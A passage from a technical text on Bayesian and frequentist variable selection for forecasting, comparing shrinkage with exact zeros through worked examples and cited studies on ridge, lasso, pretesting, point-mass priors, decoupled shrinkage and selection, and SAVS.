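The conjugate prior makes this worse. Moran, Ročková and George (2018), in *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection*, simulated 100 observations with 90 predictors, of which six mattered, and a true error variance of 3. The median estimate was 0.27 under a conjugate Gaussian prior with τ = 10. Least squares and a prior that treated the coefficients and the error variance as independent both gave estimates centred near 3. Under the conjugate prior, the posterior mean of the error variance for given coefficients is

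(sum of squared residuals + Σβⱼ²/τ²)/(n + p − 2).

The prior acts like p extra observations. If most coefficients are close to zero and τ is large, these observations add 90 to the denominator and almost nothing to the numerator.

The predictive density then becomes far too narrow. With a prior this loose, the estimates are nearly those of least squares, so coefficient uncertainty multiplies the error variance for a new observation by about 1 + 90/9 = 11. The model's predictive variance is about 0.27 × 11 = 3, but the actual squared forecast error averages about 33.

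A tighter prior avoids most of this. Moran and colleagues note that the problem disappears if τ² is close to Σβⱼ²/(pσ²). In their simulation this is about 0.09, which makes τ 0.3 instead of 10. They nevertheless recommend making the prior for the coefficients independent of σ², whereas Piironen and Vehtari favour multiplying the prior variance by σ².

Even with a moderate scale, underestimating the error variance can more than offset overstating the coefficient uncertainty. If a conjugate model also estimates σ² in the example with 100 zero coefficients and τ = 0.05, its estimate averages about 0.84, so the predictive variance is about 0.84 × 1.17 = 0.98, below the correct value of 1.06. The forecast is slightly too narrow even though the coefficient uncertainty is three times as large as it should be. Removing that uncertainty without also correcting the error variance would make the forecast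 density even narrower.

### Coefficients that drift

In the time-varying parameter models of Huber and colleagues, small changes in a coefficient accumulate. If each quarter's random change, called an innovation, has a standard deviation of 0.01, the total change over 240 quarters has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √240, or about 0.15. That is about three times the prior standard deviation of 0.05 used above for a constant coefficient.

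Estimates can track some of this movement, but old observations become less informative as the coefficient drifts. If the predictor is always 1 or −1 and the error variance is 1, the variance that a single drifting coefficient adds to a forecast one quarter ahead settles at about 0.01. A constant coefficient estimated by least squares from 240 quarters would add 0.004, and ten times as much data would reduce that to 0.0004. The drifting coefficient would still add about 0.01 with the extra data, and twenty such coefficients would add at least 0.2.

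Shrinkage is also less effective when coefficients drift. If the prior on a constant coefficient is already tight, halving the prior standard deviation cuts the leftover variance to about a quarter. For a drifting coefficient, halving the standard deviation of the innovations only halves the leftover variance in the long run.

Exact zeros therefore matter more in these models. Huber and colleagues rewrite the model so that the standard deviation of the innovations appears as an ordinary regression coefficient, which they can set to zero. The original coefficient is then constant, so uncertainty about it falls as data accumulate, and the predictor can stay in the model. In their simulations, the benefit of setting small values to zero was about the same with 400 observations as with 250, which they attribute to the longer sample also having more coefficient values to estimate.

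## When excluding a predictor beats shrinking its coefficient

Excluding a predictor removes uncertainty about its coefficient but discards the predictor's information. If a forecaster knew the size of the coefficient, shrinking the estimate by the right amount would always be at least as accurate as excluding the predictor. Exclusion can do better only because forecasters don't know these sizes and must apply a single rule to many coefficients.

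### One coefficient of known size

In the running example, least squares estimates each coefficient with a standard error s of 0.071, so the expected squared error is s² = 0.005. Excluding a predictor sets its estimate to zero, which gives a squared error of β², where β is the true coefficient. Exclusion therefore beats least squares whenever |β| is less than s.

A forecaster can also multiply the least-squares estimate by a number w between 0 and 1. The variance plus the squared bias, w²s² + (1 − w)²β², is smallest at w = β²/(s² + β²), where it equals

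s²β²/(s² + β²).

This is never larger than s² or β², so the best shrinkage is never worse than least squares or exclusion. It does no better than exclusion only if β is exactly zero.

| True coefficient | Least squares | Exclusion | Best shrinkage | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0.00037 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 | 0.33 |
| 0.071 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
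| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.0047 | 0.95 |

Shrinkage helps most when the true coefficient β equals the standard error of its estimate. Its error is then half that of either excluding the predictor or leaving the estimate unshrunk. For a coefficient of 0.02, shrinking and excluding give nearly the same error. But the best shrinkage weight w depends on β, which the forecaster doesn't know.

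### One rule for many coefficients

Ridge regression multiplies every estimate by the same w when the predictors are uncorrelated. The best common w comes from the same formula, with the average squared coefficient in place of β². If five of 100 coefficients are 0.30 and the rest are zero, the average squared coefficient is 0.0045 and the best w is 0.47. Ridge then roughly halves all the estimates, which shrinks the 95 irrelevant ones too little and the five relevant ones too much.

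A rule that depends on the size of the estimate can avoid this. Pretesting, for example, keeps estimates above a cutoff unchanged and sets the rest to zero, as subset selection does when predictors are uncorrelated. The next table uses the error formulas in *The Risk of Machine Learning* to compare the rules on three sets of 100 coefficients, giving each rule its best penalty or cutoff. Each entry is a rule's total squared error, which is also the amount the rule adds to the expected squared forecast error.

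| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso | Pretesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 are zero, 5 are 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 72 are zero, 23 are 0.20, 5 are 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| All normal with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Pretesting performs best in the first row, where a cutoff of about 0.20 wrongly keeps or drops few predictors. In the middle row, the coefficients of 0.20 are hard to tell from noise, so pretesting no longer beats ridge, and the lasso beats both. In the last row, pretesting does best by dropping every predictor, but ridge is still clearly better.

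### Which effects favour which rule

Abadie and Kasy (2019) compared the three rules more systematically in *Choosing Among Regularized Estimators in Empirical Economics*. The 2017 version, *The Risk of Machine Learning*, reports simulations in which a given share of the effects is exactly zero and the rest are normally distributed. Abadie and Kasy chose each rule's penalty by minimising an estimate of the rule's squared error computed from the data. The table gives some of the results for 200 effects, averaged over 1,000 simulated data sets. Effects are in standard errors, and least squares has an error of 1.

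| Share of zeros | Mean of the other effects | Their standard deviation | Ridge | Lasso | Pretesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 75% | 0 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 4 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Ridge did best when the effects were spread smoothly around zero with few exact zeros. Pretesting was then no better than least squares. Pretesting did best when nearly all effects were zero and the rest were mostly far from zero. The lasso did best between these extremes and was seldom much worse than the best method. A large share of true zeros was not enough to make pretesting the best choice. When half the effects were zero and the others were centred on 4, it was slightly worse than ridge.

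The best possible rule is not one of these three but the posterior mean under the true distribution of the effects, and its estimates are almost never exactly zero. Under the earlier point-mass prior, with an inclusion probability of 0.1 and a slab standard deviation of 0.5, the posterior mean treats estimates of 0.05 and 0.30 much as pretesting would. But it shrinks 0.20 to 0.09, whereas pretesting can only return 0 or 0.20. Under squared error, then, the main weakness of ridge is that it shrinks all estimates in the same proportion, and setting some of them to exactly zero is one convenient way to avoid this.

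An approximation to the best rule, estimated from the data, beat the others in some of the larger simulations. With 1,000 effects, three quarters of them zero and the rest with mean 4 and standard deviation 4, its error was 0.41, compared with 0.49 for pretesting and 0.53 for the lasso. But it needs a lot of data. With only 50 widely spread effects and no zeros, its error was 1.21, worse than least squares.

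*The Risk of Machine Learning* also applies the rules to three economic data sets. The first measures how an extra year of childhood in each of many American commuting zones affects later income. An effect of zero means that a zone is average, so there is no reason to expect any effect to be exactly zero. The estimated error was 0.29 for ridge and 0.31 for the lasso. Pretesting's lowest error was 0.41, which it reached by setting every zone's effect to zero.

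The second data set contains 214 reactions of arms manufacturers' share prices to worsening conflicts in countries under an arms embargo. A company's share price should react little if it obeys the embargo, but may rise a good deal if it breaks it. Pretesting, with a cutoff of 2.39 standard errors, had the lowest estimated squared error. That estimate was negative, which is impossible for a true squared error, so the size of pretesting's lead is uncertain.

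In the third example, a wage regression with 63 coefficients, the lasso performed best and set 24% of them to zero. Pretesting set 49% to zero and did no better. A few coefficients were so large that ridge could shrink the coefficients very little without greatly increasing the estimation error.

A forecaster can combine sparse and dense models instead of choosing one in advance. *A lava attack on the recovery of sums of dense and sparse signals* (2015) splits each coefficient into a sparse part with a lasso penalty and a dense part with a ridge penalty. With uncorrelated predictors, this shrinks small estimates proportionally, like ridge, and large ones by a fixed amount, like the lasso. Ridge and the lasso are both special cases, so with ideal penalties the method predicts at least as well as either. It normally sets no coefficient to exactly zero.

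### The worst case for exact zeros

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, object to a common argument for methods that set coefficients to zero, which is that some of these methods have the oracle property. A method with this property finds every true zero with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows, and its estimates of the other coefficients have the same large-sample distribution as if the researcher had known the zeros from the start. The property therefore seems to offer the benefits of exclusion without any drawbacks.

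Leeb and Pötscher prove that if an estimator's probability of setting the truly zero coefficients to zero approaches one as the sample grows, its worst-case squared error relative to least squares grows without bound. Their proof considers a coefficient that stays a fixed number c of standard errors from zero. Samples from this model are too similar to samples from a model with a zero coefficient for an estimator to tell them apart reliably. An estimator that almost always returns zero when the coefficient is zero will therefore almost always return zero here too. Its squared error is then c² times that of least squares, and c can be arbitrarily large.

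The statistician Joseph Hodges gave the classic example in the 1950s. His estimator sets an estimate to zero unless it exceeds n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. In the running example, this cutoff is 0.27 with 200 observations and 0.084 with 20,000. When the true coefficient is half the cutoff, the estimator's squared error is 3.6 times that of least squares with 200 observations and 35 times with 20,000. Its error falls tenfold between the two sample sizes, from about 0.018 to 0.0018, but the least-squares error falls a hundredfold.

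Leeb and Pötscher also simulated the smoothly clipped absolute deviation estimator, or SCAD, which sets small estimates to zero and leaves large ones nearly unshrunk. The model had eight correlated predictors, three with large coefficients and five with coefficients of zero. SCAD was clearly better than least squares in this case, which was the one its inventors had reported. When Leeb and Pötscher moved the five zero coefficients slightly away from zero, SCAD became worse than least squares. Its maximum error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and three times with 960. A less aggressive penalty, which no longer finds zeros with certainty, kept the maximum error near twice that of least squares however large the sample was.

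Leeb and Pötscher note that a single zero coefficient is enough to cause this problem, even if the others are not small. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for Hodges-type estimators under weaker conditions.

### How much the worst case matters

Their own simulations, however, suggest that the worst case may be rare. SCAD did well when every coefficient was either very close to zero or quite large, and badly only when some were in between. A forecast's accuracy depends on the total error over all coefficients, so a high error on a few of them can be worth accepting.

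In the running example, pretesting with a cutoff of 0.20 has 5% of the error of least squares when the coefficient is zero, but 4.5 times the error of least squares when the coefficient is 0.20. With five coefficients of 0.30 and 95 zeros, pretesting has much lower error than ridge. If about eleven of the zeros were 0.20 instead, the two methods would have about the same error. Lowering the cutoff to suit the new coefficients could keep pretesting's error below ridge's until about 23 of the zeros were 0.20.

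Other rules also do badly for some coefficients. Ridge with w fixed at one third has eight times the error of least squares when the coefficient is 0.30, and its error grows without limit as the coefficient grows. The lasso's error with a shift of 0.10 never exceeds 0.015, three times that of least squares. Exclusion differs from both because it does badly for coefficients close to zero, where one might expect it to help most.

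The number of coefficients also matters. Leeb and Pötscher keep it fixed as the sample grows, so researchers can never learn from the data how many coefficients lie in the awkward range. Abadie and Kasy let it grow, and prove that for each rule, a penalty chosen from the data then performs nearly as well as the best penalty. This holds for a broad class of effect distributions, with some extra conditions for pretesting.

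However, even the best cutoff may be useless. Suppose half the effects are zero and the other half are 1.41 standard errors, or 0.10 in the running example. Someone who knew which effects were zero could halve the error of least squares, but *The Risk of Machine Learning* shows that no cutoff improves on least squares in this case. Ridge, by the formula above, halves the error without identifying any of the zeros. Whether the worst case is rare in practice depends on how real effects are distributed.

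### Sparse forecasts when the truth is dense

If predictors are uncorrelated, a model that excludes a relevant one loses its whole contribution. If they are correlated, the predictors kept in the model can substitute for those excluded, so a sparse model may forecast well even if every true coefficient is non-zero.

Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, study this for gene-expression data. In their model, a few unobserved variables f, such as biological pathways, drive both the outcome y and the many observed predictors x:

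y = β′f + ε, x = A′f + e.

The matrix A describes how strongly each predictor depends on each unobserved variable, and e is measurement noise with covariance matrix Ψ. The best linear forecast of y from x then has the coefficients

γ = (A′A + Ψ)⁻¹A′β,

and potentially all of them are non-zero.

In a simple case, each predictor equals the same unobserved variable plus independent noise, and both the variable and the noise have variance 1. If y is also that variable plus noise, the best forecast from 100 predictors gives each a coefficient of 1/101, and uncertainty about the unobserved variable adds 0.01 to the variance of the forecast error. With any ten of the predictors, each coefficient rises to 1/11 and the added variance is 0.09. Including the other 90 predictors, all with non-zero coefficients, therefore reduces the variance by only 0.08, before counting the error from estimating those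 coefficients.

The sum of the coefficients in this case is below 1 however many predictors there are. Bratsberg and colleagues prove that the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which the lasso penalizes, also stays bounded in the general model if the noise is well behaved and the unobserved variables affect a fixed share of the predictors. They also derive an upper bound on the lasso's in-sample prediction error. This bound falls as predictors are added and rises with the number of unobserved variables, but it levels off above zero, and they did not try to make its constants tight.

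Their simulations had 100 observations, three unobserved variables and between 5 and 10,000 predictors. As the number of predictors grew, the lasso's forecasts improved, both in the sample and on new data, while its coefficients moved further from the true ones. (They left out the case with exactly 100 predictors, where the lasso often forecast much worse.) When they removed the predictors that the lasso had chosen from among 10,000 and refitted it to the rest, the error on new data rose only from 0.152 to 0.165. The remaining predictors were therefore good substitutes at first, but after four such removals the error had risen to 0.279.

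They repeated the exercise on 289 breast-cancer samples with 4,948 genes, to predict whether the cancer would spread to distant organs within five years. The score was the probability that the model ranks a random patient whose cancer spread above a random patient whose cancer did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The lasso chose 26 genes on average and scored 0.654. It scored 0.675 when those genes were removed from the data, and 0.593 after another removal. The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, chose 859 genes on average and scored 0.693. The sparse model was usable but somewhat less accurate than the elastic net, and other genes could replace the ones it chose.

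### Sparse and dense portfolios from millions of factors

A sparse model can also benefit from having more candidates to choose from. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, test this on US stocks. Their predictors are "factors", each the return on a portfolio whose weights are a random nonlinear function of 130 company characteristics. They look for the combination of factors with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

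They estimated the combination from the previous 180 months of data, applied it to the next month and repeated this each month, which gave 360 months of results from 1993 to 2022. The number of candidate factors ranged from 18 to 432 million. When there are more factors than months, many combinations can fit the data perfectly. The dense method, ridgeless regression, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The sparse method, basis pursuit, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which uses at most 180 factors. These are the limits of ridge and the lasso as the penalty goes to zero.

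The dense portfolio outperformed the sparse one when there were fewer candidates, including at 180,000, the relative size at which earlier work had stopped. As the number of candidates grew, the dense portfolio's performance levelled off while the sparse portfolio's kept improving. With 432 million candidates, the sparse portfolio priced the factors more accurately and had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.59, compared with 3.53 for the dense one. However, the sparse portfolio was more volatile and had a lower average return in the worst tenth of months.

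The final gap is small. If monthly returns were independent and normal, a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 over 360 months would have a standard error of about 0.2, although the error in the difference is smaller if the two portfolios move together. The same reversal with training windows of 12 and 60 months makes the result more credible, but with 12 months the order kept changing at the largest sizes. The dense method had no penalty beyond its choice among perfect fits, so the result does not show that basis pursuit would beat a well-tuned ridge regression.

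Afsharhajari and Li explain the reversal through the directions in which each method can move. The dense combination is always a weighted sum of the 180 monthly return vectors in the sample, so it cannot profit from expected returns in any other direction. The sparse combination can. They prove that its guaranteed advantage in average return grows with the number of candidates under three conditions:

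1. Expected returns outside the directions covered by the sample keep growing.
2. The sparse and dense combinations stay a minimum distance apart.
3. The difference between them points sufficiently towards the missing expected returns.

The third condition matters most, and the sparse method does not ensure that it holds. With fewer candidates, the extra freedom did not give the sparse portfolio a higher Sharpe ratio.

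### The cost of measuring predictors

Excluding a predictor can be sensible even when it makes forecasts slightly worse, because predictors may cost money to measure. Bratsberg and colleagues give the example of a prognostic test. Researchers have to measure thousands of genes to build it, but if the final model uses only a few, each new patient needs only those measurements. They add that a short list is easier for doctors to act on. For the breast-cancer data, researchers would have to decide whether a score of 0.693 instead of 0.654 justifies measuring 859 genes instead of 26.

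A measurement cost changes the answer for a single coefficient. Compared with exclusion, the best shrinkage lowers the expected squared forecast error by

β⁴/(s² + β²).

In the running example, this reduction in squared error is 0.0008 for a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.085 for one of 0.30. A forecaster who thinks a predictor is worth measuring only if it reduces squared error by more than 0.005 would exclude every predictor with a coefficient below about 0.09, even if none of those coefficients is zero.

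Excluding predictors reduces the data needed only if the forecast uses one fixed subset of them. A point-mass prior does not guarantee this, because a forecast averaged over models may still use every predictor. Using only a few factors does not guarantee it either. Each factor in the sparse portfolio of Afsharhajari and Li combines all 130 company characteristics, so the portfolio needs the same data as the dense one.

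Ease of interpretation is a weaker reason to exclude predictors when they are highly correlated. Bratsberg and colleagues cite earlier work on a single breast-cancer data set in which several sets of 70 genes predicted survival equally well. They warn researchers against treating the genes in a sparse model as the causes of the disease or as targets for treatment.

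## Methods that produce exact zeros

A forecaster can get exact zeros by putting a point mass at zero in the prior, or by estimating the model with a shrinkage prior and then setting small coefficients to zero. With a point mass, the zeros follow from Bayes' rule, but the posterior can be hard to simulate. The second method, called sparsification, adds very little computation, but its zeros depend on a threshold that is not part of the prior or the likelihood.

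### Sampling with a point mass

The usual tool for a point-mass prior is a Gibbs sampler, which updates one unknown at a time, given the current values of all the others. For each predictor, it

1. subtracts the current contributions of the other predictors from the outcome and regresses the remainder on this predictor, which gives an estimate b;
2. works out the posterior probability of a zero coefficient from b, with the formula given earlier for a single coefficient;
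3. sets the coefficient to zero with that probability, and otherwise draws it from its normal posterior under the slab.

One sweep through all the predictors gives one posterior draw. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.1 and a slab standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the sampler includes a predictor with an estimate of 0.20 in about 44% of sweeps. The predictors in the running example are uncorrelated, so b doesn't depend on which other predictors are in the model, and the sampler works well from the start.

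Correlated predictors are harder for the sampler to handle. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and either one, used alone, would have an estimate of 0.50. While the first is in the model, the second explains almost nothing more, so the sampler adds the second in only a few per cent of sweeps. While the second is out, the chance of dropping the first is about one in 700 million. The sampler can therefore switch between them only by including both for a while and shifting the coefficient from one to the other in small steps. In a short run, one predictor may appear essential and the other irrelevant, although both fit the data almost equally well.

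The number of possible models adds to the difficulty, because each of k predictors can be in or out, which gives 2ᵏ models. Hahn and Carvalho (2014), in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*, put the limit for examining every model at about 30 predictors, or roughly a billion models. One equation of the twenty-series vector autoregression (VAR) has 81 coefficients and about 2 × 10²⁴ models, so a sampler can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Hauzenberger and colleagues avoid point-mass priors in large VARs for this reason. Huber and colleagues also note that samplers for these priors tend to move slowly between models.

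The figure of 2ᵏ is a somewhat exaggerated measure of the problem, because a forecast doesn't require the probability of every model. If most of the posterior probability lies on a few thousand similar models, a sampler only needs to find those. Hahn and Carvalho also cite evidence that samplers can converge faster over a finite set of models than over continuous coefficients. If the researcher rules out models with more than M predictors, the computer never has to invert a matrix larger than M by M. Correlation between predictors, which is common in VARs, is probably the more serious obstacle.

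### The median probability model

A point-mass posterior spreads its probability over many models, but a researcher may need to use just one, for example because every predictor costs money to collect. *Optimal predictive model selection* (Barbieri and Berger, 2004) shows that the median probability model often predicts better than the most probable model. The median probability model contains every predictor with an inclusion probability of at least one half.

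The most probable model and the median probability model can differ even in a small problem. Suppose the candidates are a model with no predictors, one with only x₁ and one with both x₁ and x₂, with posterior probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The most probable model has both predictors. But the inclusion probability is 0.65 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂, so the median probability model has only x₁.

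The cutoff of one half follows from squared-error loss. Let p be a predictor's inclusion probability and m the posterior mean of its coefficient when it is in the model. The best forecast averages over all models, which gives the predictor a coefficient of pm. A single model must set the coefficient to m or to zero, and these differ from pm by (1 − p)m and pm respectively. With uncorrelated predictors, the squared errors from each predictor simply add, so including the predictor is better exactly when p is above one half. For the estimate of 0.20 in the running example, p is 0.44 and m is 0.196. Leaving the predictor out adds 0.007 to the expected squared error of the averaged forecast, and including it adds 0.012. Because either choice adds error, Barbieri and Berger recommend a single model only when something rules out averaging.

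The median probability model is also easy to find. The researcher keeps each predictor that appears in at least half of the sampler's draws. This requires estimating k proportions, one for each predictor, and with 10,000 independent draws each estimate would have a standard error of at most 0.005. Finding the most probable model requires comparing up to 2ᵏ proportions, nearly all of them tiny.

The optimality result mostly requires uncorrelated predictors, which Hahn and Carvalho say almost never occur in practice. If three nearly identical predictors each have an inclusion probability of 0.3, and the sampler nearly always includes exactly one of them, the data strongly support including one, but the median probability model leaves out all three. In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) prove that with exact duplicates and a suitable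 prior, the best single model includes at least one copy whenever the copies' joint inclusion probability exceeds one half. They conclude that correlation usually harms the median probability model only slightly, and less than it harms the most probable model, but their detailed numerical work covers only two predictors.

Another problem is that a modest change in the prior can change which predictors are selected when their inclusion probabilities are close to one half. Hahn and Carvalho analysed a data set on US crime with 47 observations and 15 predictors, few enough to examine all 32,768 models. The median probability model had 11 predictors under one standard prior and 7 under another. The four extra predictors had inclusion probabilities of 0.51 or 0.52 under the first prior and between 0.39 and 0.45 under the second.

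### Speed, prediction and selection

Recent comparisons of computing methods provide more evidence on continuous priors than on point-mass priors. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) tests Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampler that follows the slope of the posterior density, against faster approximations. This sampler cannot handle the indicators in a point-mass prior that mark each predictor as in or out of the model, because a discrete quantity has no slope. The main simulations therefore use the regularized horseshoe, a version of the horseshoe that also shrinks very large coefficients a little. They have 100 observations and between 20 and 1,000 predictors.

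The best approximation in that study replaced the posterior with independent normal distributions. It was 7 to 30 times faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but its mean squared prediction error was 3% to 90% higher. On real data, the approximation was sometimes hundreds of times faster and predicted about as well, but in other cases its error was more than 100 times larger. A continuous prior thus makes more software available, but accurate computation is still slow.

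*Bayesian Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Ultra-High-Dimensional Data* (Das, 2026) compares methods on selection as well as prediction. The simulations had ten non-zero coefficients between 0.7 and 2.5 in size and an error variance of 1. The table gives results for 1,000 predictors and 200 observations, averaged over ten data sets. The false discovery rate is the share of selected predictors that are irrelevant. The running times are for independent predictors.

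| Method | Prediction error, independent predictors | False discovery rate | Prediction error, correlated predictors | False discovery rate | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.015 | 54% | 0.044 | 82% | 0.15 |
| Bayesian lasso | 0.044 | 92% | 0.075 | 96% | 14 |
| Horseshoe, standard program | 0.017 | 35% | 0.024 | 44% | 15 |
| Horseshoe, approximate sampler | 0.006 | 11% | 0.012 | 21% | 200 |
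| Dirichlet–Laplace | 0.030 | 0% | 0.077 | 1% | 896 |
| Das's guided horseshoe | 0.003 | 1% | 0.008 | 5% | 293 |

Among the established methods, the horseshoe with the approximate sampler predicted best but selected some irrelevant predictors. The Dirichlet–Laplace prior selected almost none of these, but its prediction error was five to six times the horseshoe's. Das's method, which shrinks a coefficient less if its predictor is strongly correlated with the outcome, predicted well and selected few irrelevant predictors.

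The false discovery rates depend on the cutoff as well as the prior. Das applied the same cutoff to all the Bayesian methods, and a different one could change their ranking. The two horseshoe programs also gave quite different results, so the software and its default settings matter too. The comparison included no sampler for a point-mass prior. The closest method was the spike-and-slab lasso, which replaces the point mass and the slab with two Laplace distributions. With its default settings, more than 80% of the predictors it selected were irrelevant.

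Prediction accuracy and selection accuracy differed most with a million correlated predictors and 500 observations. One method first kept the few predictors most correlated with the outcome, then applied the regularized horseshoe to them. Its prediction error was 0.14, although 92% of the predictors it selected were irrelevant. Das's method had a higher error of 0.21 but a false discovery rate of 2%. An irrelevant predictor can still be a useful substitute for a relevant one, as Bratsberg and colleagues found with genes.

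### Decoupled shrinkage and selection

Hahn and Carvalho's method, decoupled shrinkage and selection, treats the choice of predictors as a way of summarising a posterior that the researcher already has. The posterior can come from any prior. The researcher then looks for a sparse set of coefficients γ that will predict future outcomes ỹ well, and pays a price λ for each predictor it uses. The loss is

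λ × (number of non-zero γ's) + (1/n) ‖ỹ − Xγ‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is a sum of squares. The future outcomes are unknown, so the researcher averages the loss over the predictive distribution. With β̄ for the posterior mean and V for the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients, the average is

λ × (number of non-zero γ's) + (1/n) ‖Xβ̄ − Xγ‖² + (1/n) tr(X′XV) + average σ².

The last two terms don't involve γ, so they cannot affect the choice. The best sparse coefficients are those whose fitted values come closest to the posterior mean's, given a fixed penalty for each predictor included.

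In the running example, each predictor has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the rest, so the method keeps a coefficient's posterior mean unchanged if its square exceeds λ and sets it to zero otherwise. The horseshoe with τ = 0.071 shrinks the least-squares estimates of 0.05 and 0.30 to posterior means of 0.018 and 0.26. With λ = 0.01, the cutoff is 0.10, so the sparse coefficients are 0 and 0.26.

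With correlated predictors, an exact solution again means searching through subsets. Hahn and Carvalho therefore replace the count of non-zero coefficients with the weighted sum

Σ |γⱼ| / |β̄ⱼ|,

which ordinary lasso software can handle, using the fitted values Xβ̄ as the data. The weights penalize small coefficients more than large ones. With the same cutoff of 0.10, this version reduces the coefficient of 0.26 to 0.22, whereas an unweighted lasso penalty would reduce it to 0.16. Some of the large coefficient is therefore shrunk twice, once by the prior and once by the penalty, but the weights keep the second reduction small.

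The researcher still has to choose λ. Hahn and Carvalho use a measure similar to R²,

ρ² = (‖Xβ‖²/n) / (‖Xβ‖²/n + σ² + ‖Xβ − Xγ‖²/n),

which falls as the sparse fit moves away from the true one. Every posterior draw of β and σ² gives a value of ρ², so each sparse model has a whole distribution of them. Their rule picks the smallest model whose 90% interval for ρ² contains the average ρ² of the full model. For the crime data it chose the same seven predictors under three different priors, so it was more stable there than the median probability model.

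This rule can remove useful predictors when the sample is small, because the interval is then wide. Take a version of the running example with only five predictors, each with an estimate of 0.30, a flat prior and a known error variance. The full model has an average ρ² of about 0.32. A model without two of the predictors has an interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.34, which includes 0.32, so it passes even though each estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. If the estimates are right, dropping those two predictors adds about 0.18 to the expected squared forecast error. The rule tests whether the smaller model is clearly worse, but a forecaster usually wants to know which model is better on average.

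Researchers typically choose λ by inspecting plots of the posterior, which is fine for a single analysis. Hauzenberger and colleagues object that this is impractical in a forecasting test, because the model is re-estimated every month or quarter and somebody would have to choose λ each time.

### SAVS

The signal adaptive variable selector, or SAVS, avoids that choice. Ray and Bhattacharya (2018), in *Signal Adaptive Variable Selector for the Horseshoe Prior*, start from a problem much like Hahn and Carvalho's. Given an estimate β̂, usually the posterior mean, they look for the γ that minimises

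½ ‖Xβ̂ − Xγ‖² + Σ μⱼ|γⱼ|,

where each coefficient has its own penalty μⱼ. They then make two simplifications. They set the penalty to μⱼ = 1/β̂ⱼ², so that small coefficients receive very large penalties. And they solve the problem with an algorithm that adjusts one coefficient at a time, but start it at β̂ and stop after one step, because they found that further steps hardly ever changed the result. This leaves the formula

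γⱼ = sign(β̂ⱼ) × max(|β̂ⱼ| − 1/(‖Xⱼ‖² β̂ⱼ²), 0),

where ‖Xⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared values of predictor j. There is nothing to tune, and a computer can apply the formula to thousands of coefficients almost instantly.

In the running example, ‖Xⱼ‖² is 200, so a coefficient becomes zero if its size is at most the cube root of 1/200, which is 0.171.

| Estimate | Reduction, 1/(200 × estimate²) | SAVS result |
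|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.30 | 0.056 | 0.244 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.480 |

The table applies SAVS directly to least-squares estimates. In practice the prior shrinks them first, so an estimate must be larger to avoid being set to zero. The horseshoe with τ = 0.071 shrinks the estimate of 0.20 to a posterior mean of 0.14, which SAVS then sets to zero. The estimate of 0.30 ends up at 0.19.

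Applied to least-squares estimates, SAVS wrongly keeps a coefficient that is truly zero in fewer than 2% of samples. However, it also drops a true coefficient of 0.15 in about 62% of samples, because the estimate falls below the cutoff. Each time it does so, the squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225, compared with an average of 0.005 for least squares. Across all samples, including those in which SAVS keeps this coefficient, its average squared error is more than three times that of least squares.

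More data don't fully solve this, because the cutoff falls more slowly than the standard error. The cutoff is 2.4 standard errors with 200 observations and 5.2 with 20,000. The probability that SAVS sets a truly zero coefficient to zero therefore approaches 1 as the sample grows. By Leeb and Pötscher's theorem, its worst-case error relative to least squares then grows without bound.

SAVS also handles correlated predictors poorly, because its formula is applied to each coefficient separately. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.99 and posterior means of 0.15 each. Both are below the cutoff, so SAVS drops both, which adds about 0.09 to the squared forecast error. With a suitable λ, decoupled shrinkage and selection under the exact count penalty would keep one of them, with a coefficient of about 0.30, and add almost no error.

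### The units of the outcome

The SAVS formula doesn't contain the error variance, so its results depend on the units of the outcome. In the running example, units a tenth as large would make every estimate ten times larger, so 0.05 would become 0.5 and 0.30 would become 3.0. The cutoff would stay at 0.171 because the predictors wouldn't change. SAVS would then keep the smaller coefficient and shrink it only slightly, to 0.48, even though it is still less than one standard error from zero. With units ten times as large, the estimate of 0.30 would become 0.03, and SAVS would drop it even though it is more than four standard errors from zero.

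For predictors with a variance of 1, the cutoff measured in standard errors is

n^(1/6) / σ.

With 200 observations, it is 2.4 if σ is 1, 0.24 if σ is 10, and 24 if σ is 0.1. The units of the predictors also matter, but less.

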